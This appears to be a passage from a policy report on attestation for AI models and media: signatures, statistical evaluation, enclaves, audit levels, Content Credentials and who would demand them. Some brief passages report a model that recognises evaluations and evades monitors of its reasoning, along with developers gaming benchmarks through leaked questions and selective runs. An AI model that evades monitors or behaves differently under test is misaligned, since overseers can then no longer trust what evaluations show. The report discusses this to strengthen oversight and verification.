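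| Prompts | The exact instructions | The hospital uses vaguer instructions and gets worse summaries |
| Tools | No internet access or drug database | A rival model gets help that Heron 2 didn't have |
| Scoring | Whether a brand name counts as a mention of the drug | Two laboratories score the same summary differently |
| Runs | One summary per record, with every result counted | Alder Labs publishes the best of several attempts |

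Software can check that the statement contains all these details and that the model's fingerprint matches the hospital's copy. That would catch some common mistakes. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (Koch, 2026) gives examples of sound evidence that people apply wrongly, such as a correct test result attached to the wrong version of a program. The paper also warns against accepting one pass when another test of the same claim has failed. Its proposed system would reject the claim until somebody resolved the conflict.

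The number of trials limits what any result can show. Suppose a model fails in a fraction *p* of cases. The chance that it gets through 300 independent trials without failing is

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰.

If a model's true failure rate, *p*, is 1 percent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is about 4.9 percent. That chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.99 percent, so 300 trials without a failure are still compatible, at 95 percent confidence, with a true failure rate of about 1 percent. A hospital that summarises 50,000 records a year could get about 500 bad summaries from a model that passed all 300 trials.

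When a test finds no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 cases, Marlow would need about 30,000 trials in a row without one. Heron 2 had nine omissions in 500 summaries, a rate of 1.8 percent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.8 to 3.4 percent. These figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble the hospital's real cases. Ten summaries of each of 30 records would provide much less evidence about new patients than one summary of each of 300.

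Repeated testing can also make a weak model look good. If a model's true failure rate is 1 percent and Alder Labs runs 20 separate batches of 300 trials, the chance that at least one batch has no failures is about 63 percent. Alder Labs could publish that batch with a valid signature. A testing laboratory could prevent this by recording every batch in a public log before it starts, so outsiders could see the other 19.

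### Proving that the test ran as stated

The purchasing manager could repeat Marlow's test herself if she had the model and the records. But Alder Labs may refuse to hand over the weights, and Marlow may want to keep the records secret so that developers can't train on them.

Trusted hardware could let both companies keep their secrets. Some chips can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area whose contents even the computer's owner can't read or change. Alder Labs would send the enclave its encrypted weights, and Marlow would send the encrypted records and the scoring program. The chip would compute fingerprints of everything it received and run the test. It would then use a key from the chip's maker to sign a report containing the fingerprints and the score. The manager could check the signature and compare the model's fingerprint in the report with that of the model she was buying.

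Brundage and colleagues report a small trial of this approach. OpenMined, which develops privacy software, worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on tests inside enclaves on NVIDIA H100 chips. The tests have so far used only small systems that aren't in commercial service. Erfan and colleagues describe related research tools, including Laminator, which uses hardware to attest to a model's properties, and AICert, which ties a model to fingerprints of its training data and settings.

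With an enclave, the manager has to trust the chip's maker, much as the library's visitor has to trust a browser's maker. A flaw in the chip, or a dishonest supplier, could make a false report look genuine. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered a harder case, in which a government might be trying to cheat. They think security features in chips could eventually make checks very reliable. For now, they expect a determined government could get round these features, and they warn that insecure chips might need replacing.

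A cryptographic proof could remove the need to trust the chip. Alder Labs would publish a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights for Heron 2 without revealing them. It would then run the model and produce a proof that those weights generated the summaries from the records. Anyone could check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing a proof generally takes far more computation than running the model, so the method is hard to use with large models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* cites research on similar proofs for training, which could show how a developer made a model while keeping the data private.

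Either method could stop Alder Labs from secretly testing a different model or changing the score, but neither shows whether the test was good.

### When a correct result misleads

Test questions can leak into a model's training data. Suppose Heron 2 had trained on 320 of Marlow's 500 records, along with good summaries of them, and made no mistakes on those. If it left a drug out of 5 percent of its summaries of unfamiliar records, it would make nine omissions in the other 180. Marlow would report the same 1.8 percent, and every detail in the signed statement would be correct, but the hospital's patients would face nearly three times that rate.

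Something similar happened to SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of programming problems from real software projects. According to *SWE-bench Verified* by the research group Epoch AI (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A signature on an old score would still be valid, but buyers could learn less about the model from that score than they had once thought. An expiry date on the attestation would help only if somebody noticed when the test stopped working.

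A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. According to Mowshowitz (November 2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card*, OpenAI reported in its system card, which covers the model's abilities and risks, that the new GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. In some tests it was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. When a model recognises a test, its good behaviour there is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere, though recognition doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour.

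Domain validation doesn't have this problem, because recognising a CA's request doesn't help a web server produce the right answer.

### What a frontier AI audit requires

The January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues covers the most capable AI systems and the companies that develop them. Auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft or tampering, and social harms such as addiction. They would look at the whole company because a model can cause harm even if the company uses it only internally, and a safe model can become dangerous if someone steals it and removes its safeguards.

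The four AI Assurance Levels differ in how much auditors can see and how much deception they could detect.

| Level | Length | Access | Could detect | Could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model through an API; some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Differences between the documents and actual practice; anything the company hides |
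| 2 | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training logs; incident records; staff interviews | Careless safety work; selective reporting of test results | Secret training runs; long-running concealment |
| 3 | Several years | All models and training data; internal messages about safety | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Tampering with chips or monitoring equipment; collusion between several parties |
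| 4 | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from all systems; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Completely new ways to cheat |

Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They expected the second to be practical by mid-2026, given investment in common methods and in protecting companies' secrets. They thought the third might be ready in early 2027 and the fourth in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

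Machines could do much of the checking. At the second level, auditors would repeat some of the company's tests. They would also develop statistical signatures of a model's behaviour to confirm that customers were getting the version the auditors had examined. These signatures would also help the hospital if it used Heron 2 through an API. At higher levels, software would monitor changes in behaviour and compare the company's total computing use with the work it had declared. A large unexplained difference could reveal a secret training run.

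But auditors would also have to make judgements that software can't make. Companies would give them safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough, and the auditors would have to decide whether the arguments are convincing. Auditors would interview staff to find out whether they follow the written rules when a release is running late. Even at the fourth level, the proposal relies on interviews, inspections and rewards for whistleblowers as well as cryptography.

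Baker and colleagues point out that even a perfectly verified score below an agreed limit doesn't show that the limit addresses the danger. If the national standard allowed Heron 2 to omit a drug from up to 2 percent of summaries, a machine could confirm that a rate of 1.8 percent was within the limit. Doctors, patients and regulators would still have to decide whether 2 percent was acceptable, and whether omitting a blood thinner should count the same as omitting a skin cream.

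Auditors also have to decide how long their findings stay valid. Brundage and colleagues propose reviewing slow-changing matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, once or twice a year. New releases and serious incidents would trigger extra reviews, and software would monitor the system's behaviour continuously. Each certificate would list the model version and safety settings it depended on, but there is no agreement yet on which changes should invalidate it. If Alder Labs rewrote the standing instructions that Heron 2 receives with every note, software could detect the edit at once, but an auditor would have to judge whether the old conclusion still held.

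### The three attestations beside domain validation

The differences are easiest to see when we ask the same questions of each statement. Brundage and colleagues give a very rough estimate of what a safety audit costs at their first level.

| | Claim | Check | Cost of repeating it | How long it stays true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Domain validation** | The applicant controls library.example | Software looks for a random value on the site or in its DNS record | About one cent per certificate at Let's Encrypt | Until control of the domain changes |
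| **Provenance** | This file is Heron 2 as Alder Labs released it | Software recomputes the fingerprints and checks the signature | Less than 0.1 percent of download time | As long as nobody changes the file |
| **Evaluation** | Heron 2 left a drug out of nine of 500 summaries | A laboratory repeats the test under the same conditions | Computing time, plus access to the model and the records | Always true of that test, but a poor guide once the model changes or the records leak |
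| **Safety** | Heron 2 and Alder Labs' procedures meet the national standard | Auditors test the model, read documents, interview staff and make a judgement | $300,000 to $600,000 | Possibly only days or weeks, if the system or its use changes |

Of the three claims, provenance is the only one the hospital's software could fully check whenever somebody installed the model. For the other two, it could confirm only that Marlow and Thorne & Pell had signed their statements, that both statements concerned this exact copy of Heron 2, and that neither had expired or been withdrawn. These checks could stop the hospital from relying on last year's audit of a different model, as long as the auditor had recorded the model's fingerprint and an expiry date in machine-readable form.

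## Who could refuse AI models or media that carry no attestation

The hospital's software could check the signatures on Heron 2 in moments, but the check would protect nobody unless the software acted when a signature was missing. On the web, browser makers had their browsers warn users about unencrypted sites. They had little to lose, because they didn't own those sites. When Chrome labelled the hiking club's pages "Not secure", the club risked losing visitors, but Google lost almost nothing as long as most other pages opened normally.

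A social platform that refused unsigned photos would block content its users come to see, and a website that offers millions of AI models would have the same problem if it refused unsigned ones.

Content Credentials are the closest trial so far. According to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), six companies, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, began working together on the standard in 2021. The coalition behind it, C2PA, now lists hundreds of members, including camera makers, news organisations, AI companies and the owners of some of the biggest social platforms.

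### The record inside a photo

A Content Credential is a signed record, also called a manifest, that normally travels inside the media file. In C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, a manifest contains assertions, which are statements such as "a camera created this image" or "somebody cropped it". Software gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it. Every manifest must contain at least a list of what the signer did to the file and a fingerprint that ties the manifest to that file (C2PA, 2025). If somebody makes a new image from older ones, its manifest can list the older images as "ingredients", along with their own manifests.

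The signer needs a certificate in the same format as a website's, but C2PA keeps its own list of trusted certificate authorities. The maker of a camera or app also has to sign a legal agreement and show that its product meets C2PA's security requirements. The certificate then records how secure the product is.

C2PA therefore performs many of the functions of a root programme. But Google decides both which CAs Chrome trusts and what visitors see when a check fails. C2PA decides only which CAs are trusted, and the platforms and apps where people look at photos decide whether to show the result of a check.

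Golaszewski and colleagues point out that the fingerprint skips part of the file, called the "exclusion range". An attacker could alter ordinary metadata there, such as a date, and the signature would still pass the software's check. They want the fingerprint to cover every bit.

A valid record can also describe a misleading picture. If someone points a signing camera at a fake image on a screen, the camera correctly records that it took the photo. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* (2026) is meant to catch this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional. As of December 2026, it covers still images but not video.

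### One photo's journey

Suppose a local newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge with a Google Pixel 10 phone. Before a reader sees the photo, it goes through several pieces of software run by different companies.

1. **Phone.** The camera app attaches Content Credentials to every JPEG photo. As Lynch and Hanna (2025), in *How Pixel and Android are bringing a new level of trust*, explain, the phone uses a new key for each picture, so nobody can use the keys to link two photos to the same person. It can also add a trusted timestamp without an internet connection, so the record remains valid after the certificate expires.
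2. **Editor.** The photographer crops the picture. An editing program that supports the standard records the crop and signs the new version. One that doesn't may drop the record, or leave one that no longer matches the file.
3. **Delivery.** The newspaper uses a content delivery network, a company that keeps copies of its pages close to readers and makes smaller versions of the photos for phones. Gupta (2026), in *The Honor System Is Ending*, warns that the tools that do this remove metadata by default "and report success", so many publishers find the record missing and can't explain why.
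4. **Platform.** A reader posts the photo on a social network, which compresses it again and usually removes the metadata. There is a good reason for this as well as a careless one, because ordinary photo metadata can reveal where somebody lives.
5. **Viewer.** Even if the record has survived, the viewer's app has to look for it and display it.

An AI-generated picture starts with a record from the generator instead. OpenAI has added Content Credentials to its images since 2024 and later added them to videos from its Sora app, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance*. The record can disappear before anyone uploads the file. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which Sora's download button kept the record, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" saved the video without it.

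A website's server, by contrast, sends its certificate straight to the browser at the start of a connection, so no editing program or social network can lose it.

The losses also compound. If the phone, editor, delivery network and platform each handle the record correctly 90 percent of the time, and their failures are unrelated, only about 66 percent of photos reach the viewer with a record (0.9⁴). For 98 percent to arrive with one, each of the four would have to succeed about 99.5 percent of the time.

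An invisible watermark can help because it is part of the picture itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, recommends using a watermark to embed an identification number, so that software can look up a manifest that somebody has stripped. Watermarks are already common on AI output. *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Google has put its SynthID watermark on more than 100 billion images and videos. Watermarking AI output doesn't help with the picture of the bridge, which came from a camera.

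### What platforms keep and display

In October 2025, The Washington Post made a video with Sora, confirmed that it had Content Credentials, and posted it on eight social platforms using the default settings. All eight stripped the credentials. Only YouTube disclosed that the video wasn't real, but viewers had to open the description to see the notice, which read "Altered or synthetic content" and didn't mention AI. One clip isn't enough to estimate how often platforms fail, but the same result on all eight suggests that stripping credentials is normal practice. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own some of these platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

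Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, ran a larger test the same year. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33 percent. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55 percent. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with their own tools.

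Indicator repeated the test in 2026 with more than 200 files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67 percent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images and was the only platform that hadn't improved. Some of the remaining failures were due to the generator, since Meta didn't seem to be adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its meta.ai site.

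These audits measured whether viewers saw a label. The Post also checked whether viewers could inspect the record behind the label. A platform can read the record, add its own label and then discard the record. An Adobe executive told Indicator that many platforms read C2PA data but sometimes use it only internally. Young and colleagues think platforms should display valid records by default and let users download or explore the full manifest. Both of Indicator's audits used AI-generated files, so they don't show how a platform would treat the photographer's genuine picture.

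### Phones, browsers and Cloudflare

Far more devices can now sign photos than in October 2023, when Leica released the first consumer camera that did so, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Recent Samsung Galaxy phones are supposed to sign their photos as Pixels do, according to heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?*. TechSpot's *Google is making AI images easier to create* describes plans to extend signing to video on the Pixel 8, 9 and 10. Apple may add something similar, since 9to5Mac's *Apple authenticating iPhone photos is just the start* found references to a feature for authenticating iPhone photos in a test version of iOS 27, though the article expects few people to need the feature.

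Software for viewing photos requires much more effort from the user. Google Messages began to support Content Credentials in September 2026, on Android only. The user has to press and hold a picture, tap "Info" and look for a section called "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). If the file has no credentials, the section has no information to show.

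In May 2026 Google made a similar check available in its Gemini app and promised it for Search and Chrome "in the coming months", according to Search Engine Journal. Chrome users would run the check by asking Gemini about a picture. This is much weaker than Chrome's HTTPS check, because people tend to ask only about pictures they already suspect, whereas Chrome checks the certificate for library.example without the visitor having to ask.

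Cloudflare can solve the delivery problem for publishers through a setting it added to its image service, which keeps the record when the service resizes a photo. The 20% in the headline of PetaPixel's *Cloudflare Joins CAI and Enables Content Credentials for 20% of the Internet* is the share of internet traffic that passes through Cloudflare. Each customer has to turn the setting on, whereas Cloudflare turned on HTTPS for its customers itself.

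### When most honest files have no record

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) describes the central difficulty, which is that anyone who wants to pass off an AI-generated picture as real can remove its record. To discourage this, a platform would have to treat a missing record as suspicious, which makes sense only if nearly all files shared honestly have one. Today most don't, and Gupta expects users would learn to ignore warnings about missing records "within a week".

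Lynch and Hanna cite research showing that when only media known to be AI-generated is labeled, people wrongly assume that everything else is real. Researchers call this the implied truth effect. Google therefore prefers to divide media into files with proof of how they were made and files without it. This is more accurate, but for now almost all media falls into the second group.

A little arithmetic shows why platforms don't go further. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the files without a record are harmful. Refusing a harmful file saves the platform an amount *H*, and refusing an honest one costs it *V*. Refusing all of them pays only if

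*qH* > (1 − *q*)*V*.

If one unsigned photo in 1,000 is harmful, a platform gains by refusing unsigned photos only if a harmful one hurts it more than 999 times as much as an honest one benefits it. If most honest photographers signed their work, so that one unsigned photo in five was harmful, the threshold would fall to four times. Much of the damage from a harmful photo falls on other people, so *H* is smaller for the platform than for society.

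Mistakes would most harm people who can't easily get a trusted signature. Fortune's *Big Tech's C2PA content credentials standard for fighting deepfakes* (2025) reports a warning from the World Privacy Forum, a nonprofit, that small news outlets and independent journalists left off the trust lists could see their work penalised or dismissed. Young and colleagues want companies to work out how to display media without discrediting honest files that lack a record.

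### Model hubs

For AI models, Hugging Face is the closest equivalent to the browser. It hosts more than two million models and is usually the first place developers look. It already shows the results of security scans by outside companies. Nguyen and colleagues say one of these companies, Protect AI, had completed four million scans by April 2025. The scanners check for code that runs when someone loads a model, hidden changes to the model's structure, and unsafe operations while it runs.

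Flagging a model as unsafe doesn't necessarily keep people from using it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a text classifier that Protect AI had flagged because loading it could run arbitrary code. It had more than 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 software projects. Developers had made 24 further models from it, some of which inherited the unsafe file format. Twenty-two percent of all the flagged models appeared in at least one project.

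Hugging Face could act most easily on its own servers. Its Spaces service runs applications that the public can try, and more than 1,200 of these applications referred to flagged models in their code. The company could refuse to run them until their owners switched to a safer model or file format, without blocking any downloads.

Refusing unsigned models would be much harder for Hugging Face, because people use the site for its enormous selection and developers could get a model from its maker's website or a rival hub. But Maven Central, the Java library repository, requires signatures and still attracts publishers, so a dominant site can insist on them. Hugging Face also has a weaker conflict of interest than most of the other candidates, since its business depends mainly on hosting other people's models rather than selling its own.

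### Cloud marketplaces and app stores

Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer business customers many developers' models through their cloud services. A customer picks a model from a catalogue and usually never handles its files. If the cloud company checked Alder Labs' signature once, when it added Heron 2 to the catalogue, every customer would benefit without doing anything. Hosting companies spread HTTPS in a similar way.

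A cloud company also chooses which models go into its catalogue, so it could give the developers of those models a deadline for signing them instead of persuading millions of strangers. NVIDIA already signs the models in its own catalogue, but when another company built the model, NVIDIA's signature can't replace a statement from the developer. A customer could avoid any signing rule by renting an ordinary server, even from the same cloud company, and loading an unsigned model onto it.

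Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a serious conflict of interest, because they all build models that compete with others in their catalogues. Requiring a signature would hardly hurt rivals, since signatures are cheap. But if the three companies also required a safety audit costing several hundred thousand dollars, they could shut out small developers while easily paying for their own audits.

Apple and Google have even more control over phones. They require developers to sign their apps, and they can reject an app or remove it from their stores. The signature covers any model packaged inside the app. But many AI apps send the user's request to a server, where the developer can replace the model without changing the app. A store can therefore check who published a medical app, but not whether its answers come from Heron 2.

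The app stores could require proof from the server's hardware, similar to Scott's proposal for attested apps. But people could still open the same chatbot in a web browser. Apple and Google also make their own AI models, so their rivals would have reason to distrust any rule they wrote.

### Company gateways

Many organisations make their staff download software from an internal store of approved programs. The hospital could do the same for models and reject any file without the right signature.

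Refusing unsigned models is much easier to justify financially for a hospital than for a social platform. Suppose a harmful model would cost the hospital $5 million, and replacing a rejected good one would cost $2,000 in staff time. Refusing unsigned models then saves money if more than about one in 2,500 of them is harmful. The hospital also bears much of the damage itself and has no models to sell.

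Few organisations seem to refuse even ordinary software that carries no attestation. Gupta says that most of those that sign their own programs have no rule for checking the signatures before a program goes into use. An attacker who takes over the system that builds the software can also get a valid signature on a malicious version. For AI models, the automatic gate that Tan and colleagues described is still a proposal.

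Staff can get round a gateway by using a chatbot on their own phones, and each gateway protects only one organisation. When Chrome changed, every website had to take notice, but Alder Labs can ignore one hospital that insists on signatures. Ignoring a large group of hospitals with the same rule would be harder.

### Coding and agent platforms

A coding assistant such as OpenAI's Codex generally comes with models its maker has chosen, often the maker's own. If OpenAI checked its own signature before running its own model, that would protect against tampering but would not provide an outside check.

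These platforms are better placed to check what their agents connect to. An agent that books a hospital appointment might use outside tools for the calendar, the patient's records and email, and any of them could be malicious. *From TCP/IP to MCP* proposes an alert about unverified tools, which would give the platform the role that browsers have on the web. Refusing a tool would make the platform somewhat less convenient for its users, but the platform doesn't usually depend on any one tool. Users could still switch to a less strict platform or, where the software allows it, approve the tool themselves.

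Websites have started to check agents as well. Under a system called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator publishes a public key, and the agent signs each request it sends. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, can then confirm that a request came from ChatGPT or Claude rather than from a program using the same name. Gupta notes that Cloudflare, Anthropic and OpenAI began using the system before the internet's standards body had adopted it.

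A website making this check is closer to the browser's position than anyone checking models. It may lose very little by turning away an anonymous agent, and its owner might welcome less automated traffic. But the signature identifies only the company operating the agent. It doesn't show which model the agent is using or whether the agent is safe. Gupta advises website owners to record the results before they block anyone, because they can't set a sensible rule for traffic they have never measured.

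### How often would a warning appear today?

Google waited until insecure pages were rare before it warned users about all of them. We can use existing figures to check whether AI models and media without attestation are also rare, although the figures measure different things and some are old.

| If software warned about... | Evidence | It would warn about |
|---|---|---|
| A public web page without HTTPS | Chrome's figures from 2025 | Up to about 3% of page loads |
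| A video posted on a social platform without Content Credentials | The Washington Post's test of eight platforms, 2025 | Possibly every video |
| A Hugging Face model without a signature | About 1,240 of 2.02 million updates, 2023 | 99.9% |
| A Hugging Face model that doesn't name its training data | 7.1% of 1.92 million models | 93% |
| A Hugging Face model that a scanner has flagged | 16,977 of more than two million models | Less than 1% |

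In 2023 less than 0.065 percent of models were signed, whereas the Chrome team had proposed to start marking HTTP once HTTPS reached 65 percent. Developers mostly download a small number of popular models, so they might see fewer warnings than the share of signed models suggests. But even if publishers that sign everything accounted for half of all downloads, the other half would still trigger warnings.

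A warning about flagged models could start now because it marks a known problem rather than a missing signature. It would be rare enough for developers to notice, though they would see it more often than the table implies because some flagged models, like the text classifier, are popular.

Chrome's first label covered only a small category of pages, and model hubs could likewise start with publishers that already sign everything. IBM says it signs all its Granite 4.0 models, so an unsigned one in its Hugging Face account should be a clear sign of trouble. IBM could publish a promise to sign all its future models, and download software could reject any file from IBM's account that lacked a valid signature. This would work much like HSTS for websites, and it wouldn't trigger warnings for publishers that had made no promise. It wouldn't stop someone from using another account to upload a doctored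 copy of Granite under a slightly different name.

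## Who would pay for AI attestations and who would demand them

Signing Heron 2 costs Alder Labs almost nothing. Testing the model costs more, and auditing the company costs far more than that, while much of the benefit goes to patients, who don't pay for the work. Unless outside assurance becomes much cheaper, someone with power over Alder Labs will have to require it.

### What testing and auditing cost

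Software can run a standard test with little human help. In 2022, Stanford University's HELM project tested 30 language models on a broad set of benchmarks. It spent about $38,000 on access to commercial models and used about 19,500 hours of graphics-chip time for the others. If an hour of chip time costs $2, the tests cost about $2,600 per model.

Models that reason at length before answering cost more to test. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, told TechCrunch in April 2025 that running seven benchmarks cost $2,767 for OpenAI's o1 and $109 for the older GPT-4o. These are small sums for a company that sells a model, but far more than the roughly one cent that a Let's Encrypt certificate costs.

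Costs rise much faster when people have to do the work. METR, a research nonprofit, collected more than 1,500 hours of human attempts for 189 tasks it sets for AI models, to measure how long skilled people take to complete them. At $100 an hour, that would cost more than $150,000, not including the cost of testing any models.

Marlow Testing would have the same problem with Heron 2. Suppose each summary costs 2.5 cents to generate, and a pharmacist who charges $100 an hour needs ten minutes to check it for missing drugs.

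| | 500 summaries | 30,000 summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the summaries | $12.50 | $750 |
| Checking them | About $8,300 | $500,000 |

Marlow would need the larger test to show that Heron 2 fails less than once in 10,000 cases. Marlow could have a second AI model check the summaries and pay the pharmacist to recheck a sample of 1,000, which would cut the cost of human checking to about $17,000. But if the second model tended to overlook the same drugs as Heron 2, a sample that small might not reveal it.

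Audits depend so heavily on interviews and judgement that even the least demanding kind might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, on a very rough estimate. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports a much lower European Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk uses of AI, but that covers the added cost of complying with the law rather than the price of an outside audit.

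### What a Let's Encrypt for evaluations could issue

A free, automatic evaluation service could only certify claims that software can test. When Alder Labs finished a new version of Heron 2, its release software would send the service the model's fingerprint and give it access to the model. The service would enter the planned test in a public log, run the test, and sign the result together with the instructions, settings and test version. The certificate would expire after 90 days, or sooner if Alder Labs changed the model, and the release software would then request another. The hospital would learn that Heron 2 had left a drug out of nine summaries in 500, and would have to decide whether nine was too many.

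*AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes certifying AI models for specific uses. An automated system would score each use from 0 to 100 on risk, alignment with human goals, effects on third parties, human control and record-keeping. Regulators would set the minimum scores for each use and country. A model that met every minimum would get a signed certificate with an expiry date. Hospitals and insurers could check the certificate automatically, and the issuer could revoke it after an incident.

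Somebody would still have to turn evidence about possible harm into a number, and that takes the same judgement that makes audits expensive. The formula also needs correcting, because Saparning defines the risk score as the expected amount of harm, yet a system passes its rule only if the score is high enough.

Even the simpler service would have a running cost that Let's Encrypt doesn't. A certificate authority (CA) can generate a new random value for each applicant at no cost. An evaluation service needs people to write new test questions, because developers can train on questions they have seen. If the service tests Heron 2 through Alder Labs' API, it has to send the questions to Alder Labs' computers.

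Let's Encrypt spent about $3 million in 2018. At $2,600 per model, the same budget would pay for about 1,150 evaluations a year, with nothing left for staff or new questions. That might cover the models most people use, but not all of the more than two million models on Hugging Face.

Let's Encrypt got its first money from companies and nonprofits that wanted more of the web encrypted. AI developers could sponsor an evaluation service in the same way, but it would then depend on the companies it tested. Insurers, hospitals and governments would have fewer conflicts of interest as sponsors. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want philanthropists, investors, insurers and AI companies to fund public assessments of audit quality.

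Much of the software already exists. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a free program for running evaluations, and the research group EleutherAI maintains another, the LM Evaluation Harness. Alder Labs could use either today, but it could also run the test ten times and publish only the best score. A free tool therefore doesn't replace an independent party that runs the test and signs the result.

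Public institutes can be that independent party, but they don't work like a CA. The UK government gave its institute's predecessor £100 million to get started in 2023, and the institute's experts study the most capable models in depth. The institute said at the outset that it would not declare any system safe, so a hospital can't get a certificate for Heron 2 from it.

### Why companies seldom ask for outside assurance

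In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a process for outsiders to assess a whole AI project, with set interview questions, a grid for scoring each stage of the work and a standard report. They tried it on a tool that tags documents at a large private company and on one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts in AI assurance, auditing or governance.

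The experts generally thought the process was sound and that professionals could use it, but one couldn't "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to outside assurance, because internal teams know the business and the system better. Participants also worried about the money and staff time the process would take. Kim and colleagues conclude that the incentives to undertake assurance "are not currently present".

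Three of the experts thought companies would be more willing if the process were designed for their industry. Participants also suggested using it only for high-risk systems and replacing some interviews with emails.

The pilots did show a benefit for the developer. In one of them, the team hadn't consulted the intended users enough at the start and ended up "building something that no one was asking for". The users disliked the system in testing, and it never went into service. Kim and colleagues recommend bringing in outsiders at the planning stage, when such mistakes are easy to fix. But a company can get this benefit from a consultant's private report, without an attestation that buyers can check, so the prospect of better projects won't by itself lead many companies to get public attestations.

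The study is small, and the researchers found the experts partly through their own contacts. Both pilots were retrospective reviews of existing systems, without data on how well the systems performed. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance, sponsored the centre that helped fund the research, so the pessimistic finding about demand is more striking than the favourable view of the process. The participants' experience was mostly with organisations that use AI for particular tasks, and one expert thought the process suited general-purpose models less well.

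Kim and colleagues suggest that regularly publishing assurance reports could pressure companies through their reputations and customers. That depends on customers choosing differently because of what they read.

### Rankings

Public leaderboards can influence developers much as search rankings influenced some website owners. Google used HTTPS as at most a tiebreaker in its rankings, but a leaderboard's order depends entirely on test results.

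Meta's behaviour in April 2025 shows how much a high ranking can matter to a developer. The ranking site Arena, formerly LMArena, asks people to compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Meta submitted an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model, tuned for conversation, which came second. The public version ranked 32nd when the site added it. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) also found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before launching Llama 4.

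Arena could have prevented the confusion by refusing to rank a model unless its fingerprint matched the released files. For models available only through an API, it could have run its tests through an ordinary customer's account. Leaderboards are among the more promising gatekeepers for evaluation attestations because developers want to appear on them, so a leaderboard loses little by imposing such a rule.

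Rankings based on votes would do less for safety. Voters reward answers they like, so a model that refuses a dangerous request may lose to one that helps. The hospital's purchasing manager also needs to know about missing drugs, which a general ranking doesn't measure.

### Contracts, insurance and certificates

Large buyers can demand attestations by refusing to buy products without them. The US government already does this for cloud services through FedRAMP, a programme in which accredited outside assessors normally check a service's security before federal agencies use it. An AI company that wants to sell to agencies through the cloud therefore has a strong reason to pay for an assessment, or to use a cloud company that has already paid for one. But the assessors examine how the service protects data, not whether the model gives safe answers.

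Buyers tend to ask for the developer's own documents about the models themselves. In December 2025 the White House told federal agencies that buy language models to obtain material such as acceptable-use rules and model cards, in which developers describe their models. Brundage and colleagues want governments to require audits of frontier AI in their contracts, with the strictest terms for fields such as health and defence. Such a requirement could affect buyers well beyond government, because a developer that had paid for one audit could show the result to every customer.

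An insurer can charge an audited company a lower premium. Suppose Thorne & Pell's audit of Alder Labs costs $450,000 and halves the yearly chance of a $50 million claim from 2 percent to 1 percent. The insurer's expected losses fall by $500,000 a year. If it passes at least 90 percent of that saving on to Alder Labs, the audit pays for itself. But insurers have little claims data on audited and unaudited AI systems, so they can't yet say whether an audit halves the risk or leaves it unchanged.

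Many insurers would rather avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to decide quickly whether to allow such exclusions, and to require frontier AI companies that sell to government to carry explicit cover for AI risks. If ordinary policies cover AI risks without mentioning them, a developer has less reason to seek special cover and pass an audit to get it.

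The AI Underwriting Company already ties insurance to outside testing. It arranges insurance for AI agents that meet its standard, AIUC-1. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced in early 2026 that its agents had qualified for insurance after certification. In this case an attestation changed a decision about insurance, but one early customer doesn't show that insurers in general will do the same. Two contributors to the paper by Brundage and colleagues work for the AI Underwriting Company and would gain from the paper's advice on insurance.

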